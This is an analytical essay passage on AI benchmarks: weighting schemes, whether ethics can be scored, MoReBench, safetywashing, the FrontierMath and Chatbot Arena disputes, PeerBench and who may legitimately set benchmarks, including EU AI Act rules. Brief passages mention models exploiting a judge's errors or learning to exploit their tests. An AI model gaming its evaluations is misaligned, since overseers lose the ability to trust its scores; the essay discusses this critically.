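Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes getting the weights from the trade-offs people say they would accept. The method, conjoint analysis, comes from market research. People compare hypothetical systems, such as one that scores 90 on coding and 60 on honesty and another that scores 75 and 80. Their answers provide estimates of how much each group values different levels of each quality.

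From these estimates, Waggoner calculates a number, u, for the value that group h places on quality k. A function g turns u into a weight, w. The benchmark then combines the groups' weights:

$$\bar{w}_k = \frac{\sum_h a_h\, w_{hk}}{\sum_h a_h}, \qquad w_{hk} = g(u_{hk})$$

Here a is the importance of each group. Suppose businesses want coding to have 80% of the weight and the public wants 40%. System A from the earlier example leads if the combined weight of coding is above 57%, which happens when businesses have more than about 43% of the importance. The developer now has to choose the importance of businesses instead of the weight of coding. Waggoner suggests that a could reflect a group's population or its institutional priority, and the two could give very different results.

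The choice of g can also change the winner. Suppose a group's value is 2 for coding and 1 for honesty. Waggoner lists three possible functions. One leaves positive values as they are, which gives coding 67% of the weight. An exponential function gives it 73%, and a logistic function gives it 55%. A leads with the first two and B with the third, although nobody's answers have changed. The exponential and logistic functions break one of Waggoner's own conditions, that a group's relative weights should stay the same when all its values are multiplied by the same number.

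The proposal therefore avoids Arrow's theorem, since it uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. Surveys can show how each group would trade coding against honesty, but how much one group's wishes should count against another's is still a value judgement.

Waggoner also wants the weights to adapt over time to changes in people's preferences and to the models' results. In one version, a quality loses weight when a model scores above its own average on it and gains weight when the model scores below that average. The model's scores would then change how it is scored, so the benchmark would not be fully external.

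Waggoner reports no experiments. The proposal's main advantage is that it makes the judgements explicit. If a developer published the importance of each group and the function g, people who disagreed with those choices could recalculate the results.

### Can ethics have a benchmark?

All these methods depend on the assumption that a test of honesty or ethics can produce a meaningful score. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that a benchmark for ethics is impossible.

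Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game about unavoidable car accidents. Players choose whom a self-driving car should spare, such as passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, or people of higher or lower social status. Researchers could use the answers to score a car's software by how often it makes the most popular choice. But if most players favoured people of high status, a car that did the same would score well, even though the players' opinions would not make its choice right.

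LaCroix and Luccioni also object to using moral dilemmas as test questions. In the trolley problem, a person can save five people by causing the death of one. Philosophers invented it to bring out conflicts between moral principles. Such dilemmas are designed to have no agreed answer, so an answer key defeats their purpose.

Their deeper objection is that a benchmark for ethics needs an answer key, which assumes that moral facts exist and that the benchmark's designers can know them. Some philosophers deny that such facts exist. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, while error theorists think that all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni do not take a side, but they argue that AI researchers cannot simply assume one.

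If philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist, it is also unsettled whether a benchmark could measure them, but this doesn't show that measuring them is impossible. A benchmark can also measure how well a system follows a stated standard, whether or not the standard is objectively true. LaCroix and Luccioni accept claims of this kind. They recommend saying that a model aligns with a particular set of values in a particular context, which requires researchers to specify whose values they mean.

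They add that even if the moral facts were known, a benchmark could not cover the endless variety of rare situations a system might meet. This is a serious problem when rare failures would be disastrous. If a system handles 10,000 randomly chosen situations without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about three situations in 10,000. A system that makes a million decisions a day could still fail hundreds of times. Tests for driving and medicine have the same limitation but are still useful for finding common failures.

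### Measuring a goal that nobody can write down

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes a different argument that doesn't depend on whether moral facts exist. Developers train a system on a proxy because they cannot write down exactly what they want. To measure how far the system is from what they want, they would need a formal version of that goal. If they had one, they could use it to design a better proxy. LaCroix concludes that for sufficiently complex goals, measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle. He exempts narrow tasks whose goals are easy to formalise, such as predicting protein structure.

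People can often recognise a failure even when they can't formalise success, which casts doubt on the argument's assumption that they can measure only what they can formalise. A company may be unable to define a good reply to a complaint and still see that a particular reply blames the customer for the company's mistake.

A developer may also have a useful measure of the gap without having a way to close it, because a good measure can be a poor or impractical training reward. In the rubric experiments, the stronger judge was too expensive to train on but still useful for occasional checks. Training on it could also have taught the model to exploit the judge's errors.

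LaCroix could answer that the stronger judge is only another proxy. That is true, and it limits what a good result can show. A medical assistant that lies even once to a patient about a drug's side effects has failed in an important way, but a thousand honest answers show only that it is usually honest in such conversations. It may still share private records or give worse advice to poorer patients.

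Testing values is therefore easiest to defend when the test has a limited purpose. A test for a pharmacy's AI assistant could check whether it warns about dangerous drug combinations, keeps customers' information private and refers urgent cases to a doctor. People with very different moral theories could agree on most of these requirements, because they follow from what a pharmacy is for.

Other tests can examine how a system handles disagreement without requiring a particular answer. For example, evaluators could check whether an assistant tells a user that an issue is controversial and describes each side in terms that its supporters would accept. Tests can also separate different groups' judgements. LaCroix cites jury learning, a method that models individual evaluators instead of averaging their answers. With this method, the joke in the earlier example could have separate scores from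 the people it mocks and from everyone else.

### Grading moral reasoning

MoReBench, a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, grades how a model reasons about a moral problem instead of which answer it chooses. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), the benchmark contains 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by experts. Chiu and colleagues found that a model's scale did not predict how well it reasoned and that models favoured particular moral frameworks.

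Grading a model's reasoning is useful because the model can give acceptable answers for bad reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). It cites a warning by Haas and colleagues that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

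Models did poorly on MoReBench, but *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes what their scores mean. In this study, the models wrote criteria for judging a dilemma, as the human experts had done. These criteria matched the experts' criteria better than the models' ordinary answers did. The paper attributes many of the remaining differences to the large number of considerations that bear on most moral problems, and some to experts who had not followed their instructions.

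This could plausibly explain some of the low scores. An answer that discusses the 12 most important of 23 considerations might be good and still score only about half. But writing criteria is a different skill from applying them. A model, like a person, can list everything that matters in a decision and then ignore most of it, so the new result is better evidence that models recognise moral considerations than that they act on them.

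MoReBench also contains its authors' values, since the experts decided which considerations belong on each list. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes testing structural conditions for competence before anyone chooses which values a system should have, and without using human answers as the standard. Such a test could reveal that a system's values are incoherent. But a coherent system could still be consistently cruel, so someone would still have to judge its values.

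None of these tests is safe to use as a training reward without further checks. A model trained on MoReBench's criteria could learn to mention more considerations without weighing them better.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that many AI safety benchmarks largely tracked models' general capabilities. They warned that this could lead to "safetywashing", or presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Eriksson and colleagues name some of these benchmarks, including ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

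A developer can look for progress that is separate from general ability by comparing a model's score with the score expected at its level of ability. Suppose a model scores 71 on an honesty test when its expected score is 68. Its more capable successor scores 80, when its expected score is 78. The test score has risen by nine points, but the lead over the expected score has shrunk from three points to two, so the developer has no evidence here that its work on honesty has improved.

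A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate with ability. A model that knows more medicine may well give patients safer advice, which benefits them whatever caused the improvement. But developers choosing what to work on need to know which problems greater ability will solve anyway. Eriksson and colleagues also note that more capable models can do more harm, so risk can rise along with scores on these tests.

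MoReBench offers weak evidence that newer tests can measure something other than general ability. Scale did not predict its results, but it would also fail to predict scores on a very noisy test. Branford and Kraft argued in 2026 that limited technical performance on a benchmark is still treated in public debate as evidence of qualities such as "safety".

### Preferences, roles and fair principles

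Anyone who writes a test of values still has to choose a standard. A developer benchmarking a tutoring system for schools, for example, could show pupils two replies and ask which they prefer. This is cheap, works for almost any subject, and lets the people who use the system judge it.

But pupils may prefer a tutor that gives them the answers. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Positive Alignment* that people's preferences do not necessarily match what helps them flourish. They want AI systems to avoid harm and also to support flourishing, which includes health, purpose and close relationships. Because a tutor that pursued someone else's idea of a good life could become paternalistic, they want individuals and communities to choose which goals a system should support.

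Another option is to start from the system's job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences represent people's values poorly, and proposes standards that suit a system's social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A tutor's role is to help pupils learn, so a benchmark could measure what pupils can do without help a week later and penalise the tutor for writing pupils' essays.

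Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, looks for principles that apply across roles. He argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true morality. These principles might come from an overlap between moral traditions, such as support for human rights, or from asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. They might require the tutor to teach pupils of every background equally well and forbid it to push a religion on them.

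A benchmark can combine these standards. Fair principles can rule out some behaviour for every system, a role can supply most of the test's content, and preferences can settle matters of taste, such as whether a tutor makes jokes. Role standards are the easiest to turn into specific tests, but they depend on agreement about the role. For example, some parents think a school tutor should answer a 14-year-old's questions about contraception, while others think it should refer the child to a parent.

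If people cannot agree on the content, they may still agree on a procedure for deciding it. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have defended a view of this kind. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure may reduce conflict over whose values count, but that the resulting proxy can still be inaccurate and people may be unable to check what the system does. He also doubts that any real procedure can be completely fair when some participants have much more power and expertise than others.

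Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that current alignment methods fail in cases of reasonable moral disagreement, where informed and careful people reach different conclusions. They consider collecting the public's opinions, training on human feedback and training on a written list of principles. In their view, none of these gives people who disagree with a controversial decision a good reason to think it is correct, or a good political reason to accept it anyway. A benchmark built by any of these methods has the same problem. A parent who objects to the tutor's answer about contraception learns only that most annotators, or the people who wrote the list, disagreed.

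A benchmark's designer could leave such questions out, or give full marks to a tutor that explains the disagreement fairly. This helps with conversation, although some parents may object even to a balanced explanation. It does not help when a system has to make a decision, such as how to rank patients for a kidney transplant. The software has to give some weight to age, waiting time and the chance of success. Any benchmark that scores its rankings has to favour some patients over others, and those who lose can reasonably ask who had the right to choose the weights.

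## Who has the authority to set a benchmark

A patient who loses a place in the queue for a kidney could ask what right a government or software company had to choose the weights used to rank patients. Political philosophers have mostly asked this question about governments, which can punish people who disobey. Their theories need some adapting because most benchmark setters cannot punish anyone, but they help distinguish a setter that has a right to set the benchmark from one that is merely popular.

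### Being accepted and deserving it

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a matter of belief. He asked why people think some rulers are entitled to obedience, whether or not that belief is justified. Philosophers usually ask whether a ruler deserves acceptance. People can accept a ruler who doesn't deserve it, such as a popular usurper, or hate a court that is fair.

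Benchmarks often gain acceptance by accident. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes an early case from Bell Labs. Around 1960, Highleyman and Kamentsky had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to post the cards to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He called the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". It was still useful for testing methods. One method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy was only 19.6% accurate on his characters.

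A dataset can still become a benchmark because one team found it convenient. The team's paper becomes well known, and rivals then have to use the same dataset to compare results. Orr and Kang cite a finding that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other fields. Wide use shows that researchers value a common basis for comparison, but it doesn't give a benchmark's creator the right to require anyone to use it, and Highleyman never claimed that right.

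In an influential account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority exists to serve the people who follow it. He held that authority is normally justified when people are more likely to do what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by weighing the reasons themselves. One of his examples is an arbitrator, who should base the decision on the reasons that already apply to the two sides. Both sides then have to act on the decision without reopening the argument, or the arbitration achieves nothing.

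A hospital buying diagnostic software already has reason to choose a system that misses few illnesses, but its staff can't test twenty systems. If following an evaluator's pass mark leads to better choices than the hospital's own trials would, the hospital has good reason to follow it. On this account, authority varies by person and subject, so the same evaluator may have none over a developer that runs larger and better tests. Raz also excluded matters that people should decide for themselves even if they might decide badly, and some parents would include a tutor's answers about contraception among these.

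The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz objected in 2003 that Raz pays too little attention to how an authority makes its decisions, so that a wise dictator could qualify as legitimate. This gap matters for the pass mark, which may serve the hospital well even though the patients, who bear the consequences of errors, had no part in setting it.

Political scientists have distinguished three sources of legitimacy. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. In a 2013 article on the European Union, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between, including its openness and accountability. Schmidt argued that strong input can partly make up for weak output, and vice versa, but that good throughput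 can't make up for weakness in either, and bad throughput, such as corruption or bias, discredits both.

These theories suggest five questions for any benchmark setter:

- What does it cost to ignore the benchmark, and who bears the consequences when others rely on it?
- Do the people who rely on its scores make better decisions, by their own standards, than they would without it?
- Who helped to choose the tasks, answers and weights, and did they know what the benchmark was for?
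- Who pays, who sees the items in advance, do the same rules apply to everyone, and where can people complain?
- Do the scores hold up in use, including for the people who suffer from mistakes?

### When a voluntary test needs a justification

The first question determines how much the others matter. If a researcher publishes 200 puzzles that people can ignore without losing anything, the researcher owes readers little more than an honest description, since anyone who dislikes the puzzles can write their own.

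A voluntary test can be hard to refuse. No law requires a company to enter its models in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. But the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (April 2025) that investors were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. A small developer that stays out may struggle to raise money, so the people who run the ranking have some of the power of a regulator, though they did not seek it.

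Self-learning systems complicate this, because the person who writes a benchmark may not be the one who imposes it. If a company trains its customer-service agent on the 200 puzzles, the company, not the puzzles' author, owes callers a reason for choosing that reward.

### Developers

In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine who could set public benchmarks for legal AI, such as tools for finding cases or reviewing contracts. They divide setting a benchmark into six choices: which task to test, which examples to use, how to run the test, what to measure, which systems to include and how much to publish.

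Developers have the strongest claim to know their own systems. They have the money and technical skill, can run any version of their system, and usually find its faults first. Their internal tests also tend to be honest, because a company that misleads itself builds a worse product. Guha and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to disclose these results.

A company that uses a test to sell its own product can tilt any of the six choices in its favor. Google reported that its Gemini model beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after prompting Gemini in a non-standard way. When evaluators ran both models under the same conditions, GPT-4 did better. Paxton AI advertised over 94% accuracy on a legal benchmark that asked only whether one case had explicitly overruled another, a task on which a program that just counts words gets a nearly perfect score.

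Disagreements over which questions a benchmark should include can be hard to resolve. An academic study found that a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters made things up in 33% of its answers, and the company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of 10%. Both figures could be right for different sets of questions, but the company did not publish its questions, so lawyers can't tell which set is closer to their own work.

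Developers may also know less than they appear to about how people use their systems. Law firms, for example, keep their clients' business confidential, so a company that sells them software often has to guess how they use it.

### Academic groups

University researchers usually have no product to sell, and they know how to design a careful test. They also have a professional interest in publishing a model's failures, which a seller would prefer to leave out. They are often the best choice for a buyer who wants an assessment independent of sellers.

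Academic researchers are short of money and access. Many legal AI tools are available only to institutional customers, and the files that would make realistic test cases are confidential. Journals and conferences typically expect researchers to put their data online, where it can end up in the next model's training set. Researchers also advance their careers far more by creating a new benchmark than by running an old one for the fifth year, although buyers need those repeated results.

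Academic independence doesn't guarantee that anyone affected by a benchmark helped set it, either. An informal survey of colleagues, like the one behind GLUE, is a reasonable way to start a research project but a poor basis for a standard that other people have to meet.

### FrontierMath and the independent evaluators

Specialist evaluators such as Epoch AI and METR can keep test items secret, test each new model as it appears and employ people to do this full time, all of which universities find hard to sustain. Their main weakness is that they depend on the companies they evaluate for money, access to models, or both.

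Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and Epoch kept nearly all the problems private. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after someone complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about it. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed substantially were unaware that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

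Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the organisation had made a mistake. Its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of o3's launch, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch would keep a separate set for independent checks.

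Later that month, Epoch wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions for 50 of these.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved only about 10% of the FrontierMath problems. The lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one in the December announcement, and OpenAI's test may have allowed more computing time or used a different selection of problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath.

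But a promise not to train on problems, as Besiroglu described it, allows other uses. A developer can use the problems to choose among twenty candidate models, which can inflate the chosen model's score without training on them. A company that owns the answers can also study which kinds of problem its model fails and write similar ones, while its competitors could not use the problems in either way.

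By the questions above, and leaving aside the errors that Epoch later corrected, the benchmark did well on expertise, and its problems were hard enough to tell strong models apart. It failed on input, because contributors did not know whom they were working for, and on throughput, because readers who compared o3 with a rival's model did not know that only one of the two companies had seen the problems. Schmidt's point about bad process applies here, since the quality of the mathematics could not make up for these failures. People began to doubt a score that may have been sound.

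Epoch could easily have avoided most of this. It needed money from OpenAI or another funder because mathematicians of that standard are expensive, but it did not need the secrecy. If it had told contributors about OpenAI's role in advance, put the ban on training and selection in writing and withheld a set of problems from the start, OpenAI could have paid for the same benchmark and readers could have judged the result for themselves. OpenAI might have refused those terms, in which case the public would have got a smaller benchmark or none.

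### Chatbot Arena and private testing

Commercial ranking platforms can claim more participants than any other private benchmark setter. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* reports the company's claim of more than five million monthly users in 150 countries. No panel of experts could match the range of their requests, and users keep submitting new ones.

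The platform turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for chess and other games. On the usual scale, a model with score Rₐ beats one with score R_b with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

so a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means about 64%. The method assumes that the results are an unbiased sample.

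*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million votes with their own monitoring of the site and found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model at once. A company could see each version's score, publish the best and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had ten private versions on the site between January and March 2025, while the researchers saw no private versions from academic laboratories.

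To test whether this helps, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, the company behind the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. With a margin of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

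The size of the benefit is less certain than Singh and colleagues suggested. In summarising a simulation, they give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but their main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena noted that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as users vote on the released model.

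Fresh votes remove the luck, but Meta still has the advantage of having tried 27 different versions and kept the one voters liked best. LMArena defends this as a service because a good benchmark should help people find the best model, and for its users that is a fair argument. But even if the scores are accurate, the contest is unfair to a competitor that entered one version, because the ranking compares its first attempt with Meta's best of 27.

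Whether the contest was unfair depends partly on who knew the rules. LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. But it also promised to state explicitly that every provider could test several versions, which suggests its earlier rules had not made this clear.

Private testing gives a company data it can use for training as well as scores, because the more often its model appears, the more user requests it receives. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. In their experiment, raising the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a test built from the platform's requests. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 items and uses an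 AI judge, so the result doesn't establish a similar gain in the live ranking.

One of the disagreements was mostly about which models to count as open. LMArena objected to an early figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The published paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from those whose developers release only the trained parameters (29.7%). The two add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

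Several of the critics also had a stake in the ranking because they worked at Cohere, which competes in it. They disclosed that the study grew out of their experience submitting models. Their interest is a reason to check the claims, as LMArena did for some of them in its reply, but not to dismiss the study. People with no stake in the ranking would have been unlikely to notice that LMArena was showing one company's model less often.

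### What the platform changed

Singh and colleagues asked for five reforms: publishing every score, including those of private versions; limiting private versions, for example to three at a time; retiring open and closed models at equal rates; comparing the models for which more votes would most reduce uncertainty; and listing every retired model. They had found that 205 of 243 public models had been retired without notice, while the official list of retired models named 47.

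LMArena granted the last request. Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it has publicly listed retired models since June 2025. It also promised in the policy to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that others could reproduce the ranking.

LMArena has since shortened its name to Arena. Under its April 2026 rules, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any model tested anonymously before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. This is stricter than LMArena's first proposal, which covered only companies that had tested more than ten versions at once. A company that gives the public early access to a model through Arena must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. In 2025, Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please voters, and LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison that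 Meta should have made this clearer.

Arena did not adopt the two most important requests. It still lets companies test several private versions, with no published limit, and gives them the results privately. It also still shows new and leading models more often, though it adjusts the scores for this. The 2026 rules refer to releasing "a fraction of the data" and do not repeat the promise to publish every vote.

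LMArena began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI laboratories, and Pulse 2.0 names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it works with. When LMArena raised its first investment, it promised never to sacrifice community trust for commercial sustainability.

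That promise may be sincere, but the platform now earns money from companies that it also ranks. Credit-rating agencies are likewise paid by the borrowers they rate, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. Arena's voters, unlike a ratings committee, don't know which model they are judging, so a paying customer can't easily buy votes. But a customer could benefit if the company changed its rules on private testing, sampling or scoring. Arena at least publishes changes in scoring in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. An October 2026 entry describes replacing a simple rule for detecting an agent's errors with an AI judge.

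### The power to choose the items

Whoever sets a benchmark can favour a company through the choice of questions, without altering any scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical models that each solve half of a large set of tasks. If someone builds a test from the tasks that only model A solves, A scores 100% and B scores nothing, although they are equally good. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, includes only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage against any newcomer.

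Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this kind of control brings power over what investors, regulators and the public believe about AI. They write the weight of item j in a benchmark as

$$\omega_j = \omega_j^0 + \lambda\,\ell_i\,a_{ij}$$

where ω⁰ is the weight without interference, ℓ is the effort that company i puts into influencing the benchmark, λ is how easily the setter gives way, and a shows whether the item favours that company. Including or excluding an item is the extreme case, with a weight of one or zero. The more a company gains from a high score, the more it pays to influence the weights. A benchmark that nobody cares about is fairly safe from this, and one that decides who may sell to hospitals is not.

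Esposito and Zhang also expect good tests to become scarcer. As models improve, only the hardest items still separate them, and few experts can write those. A private setter pays the full cost of such items but receives only part of the benefit, so it produces too few. Their evidence on cost comes from micro1, a company that supplies expert evaluators and gains if people believe such experts are rare. In its data on over 1,000 professionals, the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter. That supports the claim that harder work costs more, but it does little to show how much public money should go to benchmarks.

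One proposal is to keep current items secret while publishing everything else about how the benchmark works, including who governs and funds it, how experts write and check items, and when items are retired. FrontierMath's developers were right to keep its problems private but should have made its funding public. However, the model behind the proposal simply assumes that revealing items lowers validity, and it doesn't account for the faults outsiders can find, as they did in SWE-bench. A setter that keeps its items secret therefore needs someone independent to inspect them.

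### An exam run by its participants

Wohnig and colleagues worry about secret benchmarks for a different reason. Secrecy leaves one curator in control of access, updates and scoring. They propose to spread that control among many people, as PeerBench, their own prototype, tries to do:

1. A contributor writes a test with a scoring program and deposits a cryptographic fingerprint of both, which would reveal any later change.
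2. The contributor runs every registered model on the test.
3. At least three reviewers see small parts of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
4. The test counts towards each model's score according to its quality and the contributor's reputation.
5. After a while the test retires, and PeerBench publishes it with the models' answers and the reviews.

Contributors and reviewers would ideally put down a deposit, which they would lose if they cheated. Anyone could join, so a small laboratory would compete on the same terms as a large one. Publishing the tests after they are retired would also let outsiders look for errors.

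The details show how hard it is to share authority equally. If q is the quality rating and ρ the contributor's reputation, the weight of a test is

$$w = \max\{0,\; 0.7\,q + 0.3\min(2, \rho/100)\}$$

A test rated 1 has a weight of 0.7 if it comes from a newcomer with no reputation, and 1.3 if it comes from someone with a reputation of 200. A test rated 0 from the second person still has a weight of 0.6, nearly as much as the newcomer's good test. New members can start with a higher reputation by proving their credentials, for example with a university address, so the system partly restores the hierarchy it was meant to replace.

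Reviewers gain reputation by agreeing with the final consensus, and they can see one another's ratings. A reviewer who is the only one to notice a wrong answer key would lose reputation for it. Raising reviewers' reputations when a published test proves them right could fix this, but someone would also have to judge whether they had been proved right.

Wohnig and colleagues also acknowledge that when a model takes a live test, its developer can record the questions and train the next model on them. The fairest solution is to test all models at the same moment on new items and then discard them, but this requires a constant supply of new tests and makes developers wait. The prototype tests models immediately instead. Wohnig and colleagues present PeerBench as an addition to open benchmarks and suggest that an existing neutral body could host such exams, with modest fees and public funds paying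 for them. They report no test of whether companies could gain control of PeerBench by recruiting reviewers.

### No single best setter

Guha and colleagues reach a more modest conclusion about institutions. They judge whether each kind of setter is well placed to make each of the six choices in legal AI:

| Choice | Developers | Buyers | Academics | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
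| Test examples | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Way of running the test | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Measurements | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Systems to include | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| What to publish | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |

These judgements are about one industry, and other fields could differ. Hospitals, for example, often have staff who can assess software, while few law firms do. Still, no column is strong throughout. Buyers and public bodies are each strong where the other is weak, so a partnership between them could in principle cover all six choices.

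Buyers have a reason of their own to resist a joint benchmark, since a law firm that discovers which tool works best gains an edge by keeping quiet about it. A joint benchmark could also favor its funders without anyone rigging the results. If large firms pay for it, they will want it to cover the contracts they handle, and it may leave out tools for tenants facing eviction.

Guha and colleagues match the benchmark's design to its budget. With a large budget, one independent institution should do everything itself, on private data, as the US standards agency NIST does for face recognition. With a medium budget, a consortium should divide the work: public bodies choose the tasks, academics set the procedures, law firms provide money and legal expertise, and developers give technical help. Their model for the consortium is MLPerf, a set of tests for computing hardware that universities and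 companies have run together since 2018. With a small budget, grants should pay for narrow tests of tools used by people who cannot afford a lawyer, because those users are least able to test the tools themselves.

The paper says that no single approach is best, but it predicts that a well-funded independent institution would do best on all six choices, and it offers the other approaches for when nobody can pay for one. A consortium also has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Its members may insist on seeing the results before the public does, since outsiders would otherwise get the benefit for free, and firms that build up their own expertise may leave.

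### Independence, expertise and access

An evaluator can have all three for a time, as METR and Redwood did when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. But their access depended on OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI redacted parts of their report.

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its models is under pressure even when nobody makes a threat, because it may worry that it won't get the next model early if it publishes a harsh report. It can reduce this pressure by agreeing with the company in writing, before it sees any results, that it may publish its findings, that the company's review has a time limit, and that it will announce any refusal of access. If the company then withdraws, buyers will know and can take that into account.

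Funding is easier to separate from control. Several rival developers could pay into one fund without having any say over the test items or seeing them early, and the evaluator could survive losing any one contributor. The developers would still share an interest in an easy test, such as one that ignores a fault common to all their models. It would be safer if buyers or charities also contributed.

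Expertise is the hardest to keep independent. If Esposito and Zhang are right that few people can write the most difficult items, many of those people will also have worked for a developer. Excluding them could make a benchmark independent but too easy. An evaluator can instead publish these experts' connections, have people with different connections check each item, and bar anyone paid by a company from decisions about that company's score.

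These arrangements can make a private evaluator reliable enough for buying software or comparing models. But they all depend on the developer's consent, and a developer with a dangerous system has the most reason to refuse. A private evaluator can report the refusal, but only a body with legal powers can force the developer to take the test.

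## Benchmarks set by governments, standards bodies and the public

Legal powers don't solve the problem that a self-learning system can change after the test. A regulator that approves a kettle can assume that next year's kettles of the same model will work the same way, but a self-learning system may behave differently within a month. The regulator can either require a new test after every change, which would stop most learning, or decide in advance which changes need no new test.

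### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act uses both methods for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider (usually its developer) has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

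Under Recital 128, a system counts as new if it is given a new purpose or a new software architecture that may affect compliance. A system that automatically adapts how it carries out its functions remains the same system, provided that the original assessment covered those adaptations.

An applicant-screening program that adjusts a fixed set of weights every month fits this description well, but an agent that rewrites its own code does not. AIDE², for example, accepted seven rewrites in eight days that nobody could have described beforehand. A provider might promise to keep only rewrites that pass a certain test, but that may not be enough, because the Act requires a detailed description of the changes themselves.

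Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects loan applicants from one district. The bank never finds out whether they would have repaid, so the next round of training contains no evidence of the mistake. The provider has to reduce this risk as far as possible and deal with any loops that remain. It could approve a small random sample of the rejected applicants and see whether they repay.

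This rule mentions only biased outputs. If a system learns to exploit its tests, the article's general requirement that accuracy and robustness stay consistent throughout the system's life is more relevant.

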